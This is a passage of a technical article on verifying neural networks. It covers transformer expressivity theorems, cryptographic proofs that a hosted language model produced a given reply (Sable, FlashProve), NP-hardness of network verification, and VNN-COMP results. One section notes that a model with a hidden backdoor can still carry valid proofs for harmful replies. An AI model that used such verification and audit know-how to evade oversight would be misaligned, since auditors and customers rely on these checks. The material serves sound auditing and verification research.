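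| "Lolita, light of my life," | Gemma-7B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 1,823 | close to the novel's text | 0.33 |

Each Mistral query took over 13 hours, for five tokens after one prompt.

The dead ends can hold much of the probability. With α = 0.8, each step can drop up to 20%, so after five steps the chain may follow only 0.8^5, or 33%, of the original probability, and even less if the limit k is reached before α. The results are therefore lower bounds for the full model. The zero for Gemma-7B does not rule out gendered text, since a dropped token could have led to some. In a test with two new tokens, lowering k from 32,000 to 9 reduced the chain for Gemma-2B from 9,637 states to 499, and the result from 0.005 to 0.004.

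### What follows for a deployed model

A deployed model has a maximum context length, so it can accept only finitely many strings. Every finite language is star-free because a formula can list its strings, so a formula always exists for such a model. The class-level theorems are therefore informative only about what one set of weights can do at every length. For strings of two bits, the formula "this is 1 and a 0 came earlier, or this is 0 and a 1 came earlier" is an exact translation of the example network. The formula fails to compute parity at three bits because it accepts 101. The theorem on hard attention rules out a transformer that computes parity at all lengths, but not one that does so up to length 100.

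The theorems also don't establish what a transformer will learn in training, as parity shows for softmax attention. They mostly describe one pass through the network. A model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can do more; Jiang and colleagues cite a proof that softmax transformers with such steps can carry out any computation. A chatbot may therefore be able to solve a problem that is provably too hard for one pass.

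Class-level results are more useful for predicting where models will struggle. In the experiments in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, the theory closely predicted how many layers transformers needed for certain tasks. Testers can use such results to choose longer or more deeply nested strings on which a model is likely to fail. Guaranteeing that a particular model will not fail still requires analyzing its weights.

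## What do exact arithmetic circuits of large language models prove?

Exact programs and automata for whole language models are too large to use. An arithmetic circuit, made of additions, multiplications and table lookups, is practical even for a model with billions of weights, because it follows the model's calculation step by step. Its main use is to prove that a particular model produced a particular text.

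People want such proofs because a customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model receives only text and cannot check from it how the model was run. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dishonest provider that swaps an expensive model for a cheaper one. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that rules this out for models with about 32 billion weights.

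### A language model in whole numbers

Language models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, so their results can change with the order in which a chip adds the numbers. A proof needs a function with exactly one output for each input, so Solberg replaces the model with an integer function in which fixed rules determine how each number is rounded.

Each weight becomes a whole number from −127 to 127, multiplied by a power of two shared by all the weights in its column. A weight of 0.3 could become 77/256, or about 0.3008. Sums of products are then exact, but they have more digits than their inputs, so the integer model rounds them before the next step.

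Curved functions become tables. For softmax, the table returns 1,024·e^(−d), rounded to a whole number, where d is how far a score lies below the highest one. The attention example in the previous section had scores 0 and log 3, values 10 and 2, and an output of 4. With the table, the weights are 341 and 1,024 instead of 1 and 3, and the weighted average is

(341·10 + 1,024·2)/1,365 ≈ 3.9985.

A token whose weight is less than 1/2,048 of the largest gets a weight of exactly zero.

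Choosing the next token also has to be deterministic. The integer model either takes the highest-scoring token or samples with a seed. The seed comes from a hash of the prompt, the settings, a fingerprint of the weights and a random number that the client supplies, so the provider cannot choose the seed.

### A ReLU and a rounding step as constraints

The proof works in a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Arithmetic in this field replaces every result with its remainder after division by p. For example, if p = 101, −1 becomes 100. Sable uses p = 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, about 2.1 billion, because numbers of this size fit in one machine word.

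A ReLU with weighted sum x and output y can use the complementarity conditions from earlier, except that a finite field has no "greater than". Lookups in a list therefore replace the two inequalities:

y is in the list 0, 1, …, 31

y − x is in the list 0, 1, …, 31

y·(y − x) = 0

For x = −1, the last condition allows y = 0 or y = −1. In this field, −1 is 100, which is not in the list, so y = 0. For x = 3, y = 0 would make y − x equal to −3, or 98, which is not in the list either, so y = 3. These constraints match the ReLU for every whole number x from −31 to 31. The Qwen models that Sable handles instead use a smooth function, Swish, whose values Sable looks up in a table.

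Rounding needs more care. To divide a by 2^k and round to the nearest whole number c, Sable requires

0 ≤ a + 2^(k−1) − 2^k·c < 2^k.

For a = 13 and k = 2, the condition is 0 ≤ 15 − 4c < 4. The only whole number solution is c = 3, which is 13/4 = 3.25 rounded. But in the field with p = 101, c = 29 also passes, because 15 − 4·29 = −101, which leaves remainder 0. A dishonest provider could then claim that 13/4 rounds to 29. A second lookup prevents this by requiring c to lie between −16 and 15, which keeps 15 − 4c between −45 and 79, so it cannot wrap around the prime.

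Solberg gives such bounds for every constraint and proves that, within them, a constraint holds in the field exactly when it holds for ordinary whole numbers. The margin is small, since a sum of products in one layer can reach 2^29 and a softmax total 2^30, while the prime is just under 2^31. During development, before Sable had one of these bounds, a random search found wrong values that satisfied the constraints.

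The constraints only have to check a result, which can be easier than computing it. For example, to prove which attention score is the highest, the prover (the program that makes the proof) selects one score. Each lookup in the softmax table uses d, the selected score minus another score. The table has no entry for negative d, so a lookup fails if any other score is higher.

### From constraints to a proof

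For a text of 16,384 tokens, the prover has to account for about 600 billion intermediate values and 700 billion lookups. The verifier, the program that checks the proof, reads only a tiny part of them.

The prover first commits to the weights and the intermediate values by adding redundancy with an error-correcting code and hashing the result into a short fingerprint. It can later reveal chosen positions, and any change to the data would change the fingerprint. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute their fingerprint.

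Next, the prover shows that all the constraints hold. Suppose there are only two, and their errors e0 and e1 should both be zero. The verifier picks a random number r, and the prover has to show that

(1 − r)·e0 + r·e1 = 0.

This holds for every r if both errors are zero and for at most one r otherwise, so a false claim passes with probability at most 1/101 in the small field. With 2^n constraints, the verifier picks n random numbers, and the probability is at most n divided by the field size. Sable draws these numbers from a larger field with about 2^124 elements. A protocol called sumcheck then reduces the combined equation to a few claims about the committed data.

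The lookups also reduce to one equation. If a1, …, aN are the values looked up and m(v) is how often the table entry v occurs among them, then

Σ 1/(Z − ai) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v)

for every Z, and the verifier tests this at a random Z. A value outside the table leaves a fraction on the left that nothing on the right can match. There is one exception: if the same wrong value occurs p times, its fractions add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero in the field. The 700 billion lookups are more than 300 times p, so Sable splits them into groups of at most 2^30 and tests each group.

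In practice, the random numbers come from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. The proof is therefore a file that anyone can check later. Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2^(−103), which is an upper bound on the chance that a false statement passes.

### The cost of a proof

*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that such proofs used to take many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. On one graphics processor (GPU), Sable proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Proving the tokens takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, and a 4,096-token proof costs about 6.4 cents. The proof is a 134.8 MiB file, which one processor core checks in 19 seconds. Checking the proof is slower than running the model on a GPU, but it requires neither a GPU nor the model's weights.

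Researchers from Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and StarkWare introduced a similar system, FlashProve, in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve also replaces the model with an integer function, and its proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing about the weights. The table combines Solberg's figures with those from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

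| | Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in one proof | up to 16,384 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second | 44 | about 110 |
| Size of a proof | 134.8 MiB | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it on one core | 19 s | 21 s |
| Time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Hides the weights | no | yes |

The last two ratios are not directly comparable because Solberg's baseline is Sable's own serving program, while FlashProve's is a widely used one running on eight GPUs. FlashProve also needs 39 minutes of preparation per model, which then covers about 16 million requests.

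A FlashProve proof also covers less of a reply than a Sable proof does. According to Solberg, by default it proves only that one token is the model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional mode checks every token, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the sampling, and the rule for when to stop. If it did not cover the stopping rule, a provider could cut an answer short and still prove the part it sent.

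FlashProve has stronger evidence that its method is correct. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that honest proofs pass, that false statements almost never do, and that the proofs hide the weights. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. The prover has not been formally proved correct. A bug in it could make honest proofs fail or leak information, but could not make a correct verifier accept a false statement.

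### The circuit describes a new model

The circuit is exact for the integer model, not for the model the developer trained. On text from Wikipedia, Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. About a third of this gap came from storing the vectors behind attention scores in 8 bits, and using more bits there would make the proof 30% to 68% slower. For two newer Qwen3 models, the top token matched at 82.4% and 88.7% of positions. With FlashProve, it matched at about 91% and 93% of positions on two sets of text.

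Scores on standard tests fell much less. The integer versions of both Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a broad exam and within 1.7 on school mathematics problems. But behaviour can change even when scores stay similar. On the mathematics problems, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, while the original began only 92 that way.

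The provider therefore has to serve the integer model if it wants to prove its replies. Solberg's serving program generates text for one user as fast as a common 8-bit version of the model. When handling 32 requests at once, it generates text at 79% of that version's speed and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

The integer model also covers slightly fewer inputs than the original, because it is undefined on any input that pushes an intermediate value out of range. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble. Someone who knows the weights might still construct one, and the provider could not prove its reply to that input.

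In *FlashProve-Next*, a separate project from Anthropic's, Song (2026) objects that providers don't run integer models. Song's system commits to the floating-point model and checks a random sample of its computation, allowing for rounding. This gives a statistical guarantee about the floating-point model instead of an exact guarantee about an integer version. At the default setting, a provider can skip or falsify just under half of the computation and still pass.

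This threshold determines how many random checks are needed. If at least half the work is bad, each check misses it with probability at most 1/2, so 105 checks all miss it with probability at most 2^(−105). Even a provider that tries 2^64 times succeeds with probability at most 2^(−41). Song's system samples three kinds of work separately, so it needs 315 checks. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises that number to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. So far, a proof with 153 checks for a model with 0.6 billion weights takes 450 seconds of GPU time.

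### Which function ran, and how it behaves

A Sable proof establishes that the committed weights, run through the published integer function on a given prompt and seed, give exactly the tokens in the reply. If two proofs use the same fingerprint, the same model produced both replies. A proof does not establish that a reply is true or harmless, or that the model would respond well to a different prompt. If a model has a hidden backdoor, every reply it gives can still have a valid proof, including the harmful ones.

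Suppose a provider hides the weights of a small network and proves that its output at (0, 1) is 1. The proof does not show whether the provider has the example network or ReLU(x1 + x2), because both output 1 there. At (1, 1), however, the example network outputs 0 and ReLU(x1 + x2) outputs 2. Publishing the weights would settle the question for a network with three neurons, but for a language model, someone would still have to work out what the weights do on other prompts. The circuit does not help with this, because its billions of intermediate values are no easier to interpret than the model's own.

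Many proofs together can support a limited claim about behaviour. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed combining proofs over a data set, so that a developer can show that a model reaches a stated benchmark score while keeping its weights secret. At Sable's speed, proving the answers to 2,000 exam questions with 1.4 million tokens of prompts would take roughly nine hours on one GPU. The proofs would prevent the developer from inventing the score, but the score would cover only those 2,000 questions. A guarantee for all prompts would require the kind of verification described earlier for much smaller networks.

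### Customers, auditors and treaty partners

A customer could use these proofs to check that a provider has not substituted a cheaper model. With Sable, the customer has to supply the random number and get the model's fingerprint from someone other than the provider. The customer also has to see the whole prompt, including any instructions the provider added, which many companies keep secret. Each answer would also require a 134.8 MiB download, which few customers would want.

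Solberg therefore recommends Sable for auditors of models with public weights. Sable is unsuitable for secret weights, because each proof reveals a few values computed from them, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them all. FlashProve hides the weights, so it suits commercial models better. Customers could check that their replies came from a model with the same fingerprint as one an evaluator had tested, so the test results would apply to the model in use.

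Anthropic also suggests using the proofs for internal security, since an attacker inside a company might tamper with a model's output, and for verifying compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. The parties to an agreement with such requirements could check that a declared model produced the outputs attributed to it. They would need other methods, such as inspecting data centres, to detect undeclared models, because nobody has to produce a proof for a model they keep secret.

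## Which questions stay hard after the translation?

A proof that a model produced one reply leaves open questions about what the model does on other inputs. No translation can make such questions easy for every network unless P = NP. Suppose one program could translate any ReLU network into another object in polynomial time, and a second could use that object to answer an NP-hard question about the network in polynomial time. Running both would answer the question in polynomial time, which would prove P = NP. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, at least one of the two steps must be slow for some networks.

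A mixed-integer program is quick to write, but leaves the difficulty to the solver. A list of linear pieces answers many questions with one linear program per piece, but the list can be exponentially longer than the network. Let d(x) be the distance from x to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Four ReLUs compute it:

d(x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(2x − 2)

Stargalla and colleagues prove that, for two or more inputs, the network

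ReLU(0.4 − d(x1) − … − d(xn))

has 1 + 4^n linear regions. Its graph has a small peak with 2^n sides at each of the 2^n corners of the unit cube, and is flat elsewhere. With 20 inputs, the network has 81 neurons and the list has more than a trillion entries. This holds whether or not P = NP. Yet the network's maximum is obviously 0.4, so a long list does not imply a hard question.

A short translation can also exist but be hard to find. The formula 0 exactly translates any network that outputs zero for every input, but recognising such a network can be as hard as solving a logic problem.

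### From a logic formula to a network

3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "x1 or x2 or not x3", is satisfied. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used 3-SAT to show that finding an input that violates a stated property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP.

In the version by Stargalla and colleagues, each clause becomes one ReLU. For "x1 or x2 or not x3", it is

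ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − (1 − x3)).

Each true part of the clause subtracts 1, so on binary inputs the neuron outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Subtracting the outputs of all the clause neurons from 1 gives 1 if every clause is true and at most 0 otherwise.

The example network computes a function of this form, built from the exclusive-or formula "(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or not x2)". If s = x1 + x2, the clause neurons are ReLU(1 − s) and ReLU(s − 1), the second of which is z2. Subtracting both from 1 and applying a final ReLU gives the network's function, max(0, min(s, 2 − s)).

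Inputs between 0 and 1 cause a problem. If we add the clauses "x1 or not x2" and "not x1 or x2", no assignment satisfies all four, and the output is 0 at every corner. But at (0.5, 0.5) all four clause neurons output 0, so the network outputs 1. (The paper's own example leaves out "x1 or not x2", and x1 = 0, x2 = 1 satisfies the other three.) Stargalla and colleagues fix this by subtracting the distances d(xi) as well. For n variables, the final network is

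ReLU(1/(n + 1) − d(x1) − … − d(xn) − the sum of the clause neurons).

- At a satisfying assignment, all the distances and clause neurons are zero, so the output is 1/(n + 1).
- If some input is at least 1/(n + 1) away from both 0 and 1, its distance alone brings the output to zero.
- Otherwise, the inputs lie close to one corner. If that corner makes a clause false, the clause's neuron still outputs at least 1 − n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which again brings the output to zero.

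The output can therefore exceed zero if and only if the formula has a solution. Encoding a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses takes only 801 neurons, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Sälzer and Lange later repaired gaps in the original proof and showed that the problem is already hard for much simpler networks. It remains hard with one hidden layer and one output, even if every weight and bias must be zero, a single fixed negative value or a single fixed positive value.

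### A short proof for "yes", but perhaps not for "no"

The problem is in NP because an activation pattern, which takes one bit per neuron, serves as a certificate, a short proof that a violating input exists. From the pattern, a checker can write down the region's formula and inequalities, then use linear programming to find the largest output there. Stargalla and colleagues prove that the numbers in these formulas stay short enough for the check to take polynomial time. For instance, the pattern "z1 and y on, z2 off" is enough to prove that the example network's output can exceed 0.9. Its formula is s and its region is 0 < s ≤ 1, so the maximum is 1.

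A proof that no violating input exists has to rule out every pattern. If every safe network had a short proof of safety, NP would equal coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, so some safe networks probably have no proof short enough to write down.

Checking a translation of one network into another means deciding whether the two compute the same function. Stargalla and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete for networks with two or more hidden layers. With one hidden layer, an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time by subtracting one network from the other, grouping the neurons that switch along the same boundary, and testing whether their bends cancel, as they do in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

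### Counting regions

The proof that counting linear regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer starts from a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and gives each edge one neuron. A triangle gives

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x3) + ReLU(x1 − x3).

The order of the three inputs determines which neurons are on, so the network has six regions. They correspond to the six ways to put an arrow on each edge of the triangle without creating a cycle. Counting such arrangements for graphs in general is #P-hard, so counting regions is too.

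For networks with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard, because the 3-SAT network has more than one region exactly when the formula has a solution. This holds for the four definitions of a region that depend only on the network's function. If regions are defined as activation patterns, the question is trivial, because any nonzero weight in the first layer creates a second region.

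| Question | One hidden layer | Two or more hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Can the output be positive? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Do two networks compute the same function? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Does the function have more than one linear region? | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| How many linear regions does it have? | #P-hard | NP-hard even to approximate |

Stargalla and colleagues turn a formula with n variables and k solutions into a network with three hidden layers and exactly 1 + k·2^n regions. An algorithm that could tell 1 region from at least 1 + 2^n could therefore decide whether the formula has a solution.

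For some definitions, a computer can count the regions using polynomial memory, though this can take exponential time. It goes through all possible activation patterns one at a time, tests each with linear programs, and stores only a running total. Storing every formula already seen would take too much memory, so to count distinct formulas, the algorithm goes through every formula up to a maximum length and checks whether any region uses it. It is still unknown whether any algorithm can always find the smallest number of convex pieces.

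### Networks with few inputs

The 3-SAT network has one input per variable, so verification may be easier for networks with few inputs. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) analyse the obvious algorithm, which lists the regions layer by layer and solves a linear program on each. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, it takes about n^(h·d) steps, times a polynomial. For five inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, n^(h·d) is 10^20.

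A much better algorithm would take f(d)·N^c steps, where N is the length of the network's description, f is any function and c is a constant independent of d. Problems with such an algorithm form the class FPT (fixed-parameter tractable). For d = 10 and N = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2^d·N² steps needs about a billion, while one that takes N^d steps needs 10^30. Checking whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output is in FPT.

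Verification is probably not fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the number of inputs, because Froese and colleagues prove that it is W[1]-hard in that parameter, even with one hidden layer. This means that an FPT algorithm for verification would give one for the standard W[1] problem, which is to decide whether a graph contains a clique of size k, a set of k nodes that are all joined to one another. Trying every set of k nodes in a graph with n nodes takes about n^k steps, and no one has found an FPT algorithm for the problem.

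The proof uses a version of the problem in which the nodes have k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour. Each node has its own number, taken from a set such as 1, 2, 4, 8 in which every pair has a different sum, so the sum of two inputs can identify an edge. The network's maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists, and at least 1 lower if it does not. For three colours, the maximum is either 6 or at most 5. Because the network has only k inputs, an FPT verifier would also find cliques in FPT time.

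Each extra layer makes the problem hard for a higher class (W[2], W[3] and so on), and researchers believe each class is strictly larger than the one before. Depth alone can also make the problem hard, since deciding whether the output can be positive is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited.

### What the refuted hypothesis supported

To show how slow the best algorithm must be, researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because NP-hardness alone is not enough. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under this assumption, Stargalla and colleagues showed that counting the regions of a network with d inputs and two or more hidden layers takes time exponential in d, for the definitions of a region that depend only on the function. Froese and colleagues used the same assumption to show that listing all the regions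 is essentially the best way to verify a network.

OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis with algorithms for 3-SAT. Both run in time 2 to the power of roughly n·log log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than 2^(c·n) for every c > 0. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October 2026 without human input. Both algorithms also count the solutions.

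The two lower bounds for networks have therefore lost their support. They may still be true, because a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The NP-, #P- and W[1]-hardness results are unaffected because their proofs don't use the hypothesis.

Other hypotheses can replace it:

- **The Satisfiability Hypothesis** dates from 1990 and survives the new algorithms. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, prove that it is equivalent to saying that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. Applied to the 3-SAT network, their method rules out verifying all networks with d inputs in time 2^(d^0.99) times a polynomial.
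- **The k × k Clique Hypothesis**, which Szeider proposed, concerns graphs with k rows of k nodes and asks for a clique with one node from each row. According to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, it implies that the exponent k in the n^k clique search can be improved by at most a constant factor. The network built from a clique problem has only k inputs, so the same would hold for d in verification.

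W[1]-hardness is evidence of difficulty only if FPT ≠ W[1]. This is still the standard assumption, but it can no longer be supported by the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies it. The refutation of that hypothesis implies that FPT equals M[1], a class contained in W[1], but Molter explains that this does not settle whether FPT equals W[1]. Even before the refutation, Bottesch (2018), in *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*, argued that FPT ≠ W[1], which implies P ≠ NP, is probably harder to prove than P ≠ NP. A W[1]-hardness result is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than an NP-hardness result.

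Like OpenAI's algorithm, Anthropic's makes no difference to verification in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier methods only above about 2^(2.2·10^12) variables. His improvements lower this threshold to about 2^(8.6·10^9), and he argues that no algorithm built on the same grid construction can gain anything below about 2^6000 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow adds that the algorithms give nothing new for many other NP problems, because rewriting them as 3-SAT takes too many variables. Verification is likely to have the same difficulty, since each multiplication by a weight would need many true-or-false variables.

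### When no algorithm exists

A ReLU network has finitely many activation patterns, so a verifier can always try them all. A transformer without a length limit accepts infinitely many strings, and some questions about it are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. *The Counting Power of Transformers* proves this using the fact that softmax transformers can test polynomial relations between symbol counts. Suppose a transformer accepts exactly the strings whose number of a's, p, and number of b's, q, satisfy

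p² − 2q² = 1.

It accepts aaabb, because 9 − 8 = 1. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one string means deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this for all polynomial equations. Translating the transformer into another object cannot help, because an algorithm that translated it and then found the answer would decide the original question.

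Fixed precision can make the question decidable. If every number in the transformer comes from one finite set, the transformer matches a formula of temporal logic, as described earlier. Software can turn the formula into a finite automaton and check whether the automaton accepts any input. Rounding everywhere except inside attention is not enough, because the resulting transformers match C-RASP programs, and the equivalence of two C-RASP programs is undecidable.

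Decidable questions can still be very hard. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed in 2024 that for some transformers with fixed-width arithmetic, deciding whether the model accepts any input at all is NEXPTIME-hard. Such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP. A limit on the context length also makes every question decidable, because an algorithm can check every possible text, but the number of texts is astronomical.

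### What this means for trained networks

All these results concern the worst case over a class of networks, so they do not show whether a particular network is hard to verify. The proofs use networks whose weights encode a formula or a graph, and training may rarely produce anything similar.

Questions about a large network can be easy to answer. If bounds show that all but ten neurons are stable, at most 2^10 = 1,024 linear programs are enough to settle a question about the network's output, however many neurons it has. Training can help reduce the number of unstable neurons, as it did for the provably robust digit classifier described earlier. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that counting regions may also be faster for trained networks, since these seem to have fewer regions.

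But nothing guarantees that training avoids the hard cases. Unless P = NP, a verifier that is fast on many trained networks must be using some property they share, and it may slow down on a network without that property. Designers can sometimes build in a helpful property. For example, Froese and colleagues show that the L1-Lipschitz constant, a measure of how quickly a network's output can change, can be computed in polynomial time for input-convex networks, whose graphs never curve downwards. Computing it is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general.

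## How large a network can be verified exactly?

Since 2020, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has tested verifiers on a shared set of networks. In 2026, the winning program settled every question about the largest network, which had 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but left almost four in ten questions open on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The practical limit therefore depends less on the number of parameters than on what the network computes and which questions are asked about it.

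### The 2026 competition

Each task, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier must either prove the property or return a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only for a tool that is right more than 15 times out of 16. All tools run on rented computers of equal cost, and most teams chose one with a 24 GB GPU.

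The main track had 24 benchmarks, or groups of related instances, with 3,373 instances in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Almost a third of the instances came from one benchmark of very small text classifiers. α,β-CROWN solved all of those instances and 91% of the rest. The table shows its results on seven benchmarks.

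| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network, 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Residual networks, 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
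| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Networks built from 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 s | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |

The 3-SAT networks resemble those in the previous section's hardness proofs. α,β-CROWN solved all 100 of them, so formulas with up to 100 variables can be solved even though the problem is NP-hard.

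These percentages don't show how often a verifier would succeed on an arbitrary question. The VGG-16 benchmark has only 18 questions, and some of those allow only one pixel to change. The α,β-CROWN team made the benchmarks of residual networks and vision transformers, and it left out questions that a basic method could already answer, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

One benchmark comes with results on unselected questions. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The verifier ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 questions. But training networks to be easy to verify makes them less accurate. The most accurate of the classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs got 85% right, while networks trained only for accuracy exceed 95%. Another got 84% right, and was provably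 still right on 66% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255.

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, under the same scoring and on the same choice of hardware, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The mix of benchmarks has changed too much to compare overall scores, but more tools can now attempt hard networks. Seven tools competed in 2025 and 13 in 2026. The main track contains only benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and it grew from 16 to 24. VGG-16 joined it in 2026, although it has been a benchmark since 2022, so the size of the largest network has not grown in four years.

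Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, solved 3,108 instances in the main track without a wrong answer. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Bounds, slopes and splits

α,β-CROWN encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and uses them to bound the output. Suppose we want to prove that the example network never outputs more than 1.2 on the unit square. There, with s = x1 + x2 as before, y = s − 2·z2, and z2 = ReLU(s − 1) may be on or off. The two lines are

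α·(s − 1) ≤ z2 ≤ s/2,

and the lower one is valid for any α between 0 and 1. Since y contains −2·z2, an upper bound on y needs the lower line:

y ≤ s − 2α·(s − 1) = (1 − 2α)·s + 2α.

The right-hand side depends only on the inputs, and its maximum over the square is easy to find because each input can be considered separately. Setting α = 0 gives a bound of 2, which is too weak to prove the property, but α = 0.5 gives a bound of 1, which is enough. The program improves α in small steps, much as a training algorithm does with weights.

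In a deeper network, the program repeats the substitution layer by layer, from the output back to the inputs. Each step is mostly matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly, so the program can bound the output without solving a linear program.

If the bounds are still too weak, the program splits an undecided neuron, as in branch and bound. Suppose it had kept α = 0 and split z2. Then y = s in the "off" case and y = 2 − s in the "on" case, but both formulas still reach 2 somewhere on the square. The bound has to take into account that "off" means s ≤ 1. In that case 1 − s is never negative, so for any β ≥ 0,

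y ≤ s + β·(1 − s).

With β = 1 the bound is 1. In the "on" case, adding β·(s − 1) to 2 − s also gives 1. Both cases are now below 1.2, which completes the proof. If either were not, the program would split more neurons and handle many cases in parallel. This splitting makes it a complete verifier for ReLU networks. It uses the full mixed-integer program only for smaller networks, with bounds from the method above.

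One entrant, SuperSimple, is deliberately simple. It searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds with adjustable α, without splitting any neurons. It solved 1,551 instances, about half as many as the winner.

Other tools push a set of possible values forward through the network. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which are symmetric, flat-sided shapes. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a linear layer transforms a zonotope exactly, and only ReLUs whose inputs could be either positive or negative make the enclosure looser.

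Memory also limits the size of the network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that standard programs for computing bounds need all the weights and the coefficients of the lines on one GPU. It adapts methods from large-scale training to spread them over several GPUs, which makes room for a larger network but doesn't tighten its bounds.

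### Products, softmax and normalisation

In a ReLU network, splitting enough neurons eventually leaves a linear formula. In a transformer it does not, because attention scores are sums of products q·k in which both factors depend on the input. A verifier has to enclose each product between flat planes. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two planes bound the product from above:

q·k ≤ 1 + q − k

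q·k ≤ 1 − q + k

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The first plane gives 3 there, and the second gives −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the product is also −1, but the planes' values are swapped. An earlier standard method always uses the first plane.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two planes with a ReLU. In this example, the smaller of the two bounds is

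1 + q − k − ReLU(2q − 2k).

This ReLU can be replaced by the line α·(2q − 2k), as in an ordinary network, which gives

q·k ≤ 1 + (1 − 2α)·(q − k).

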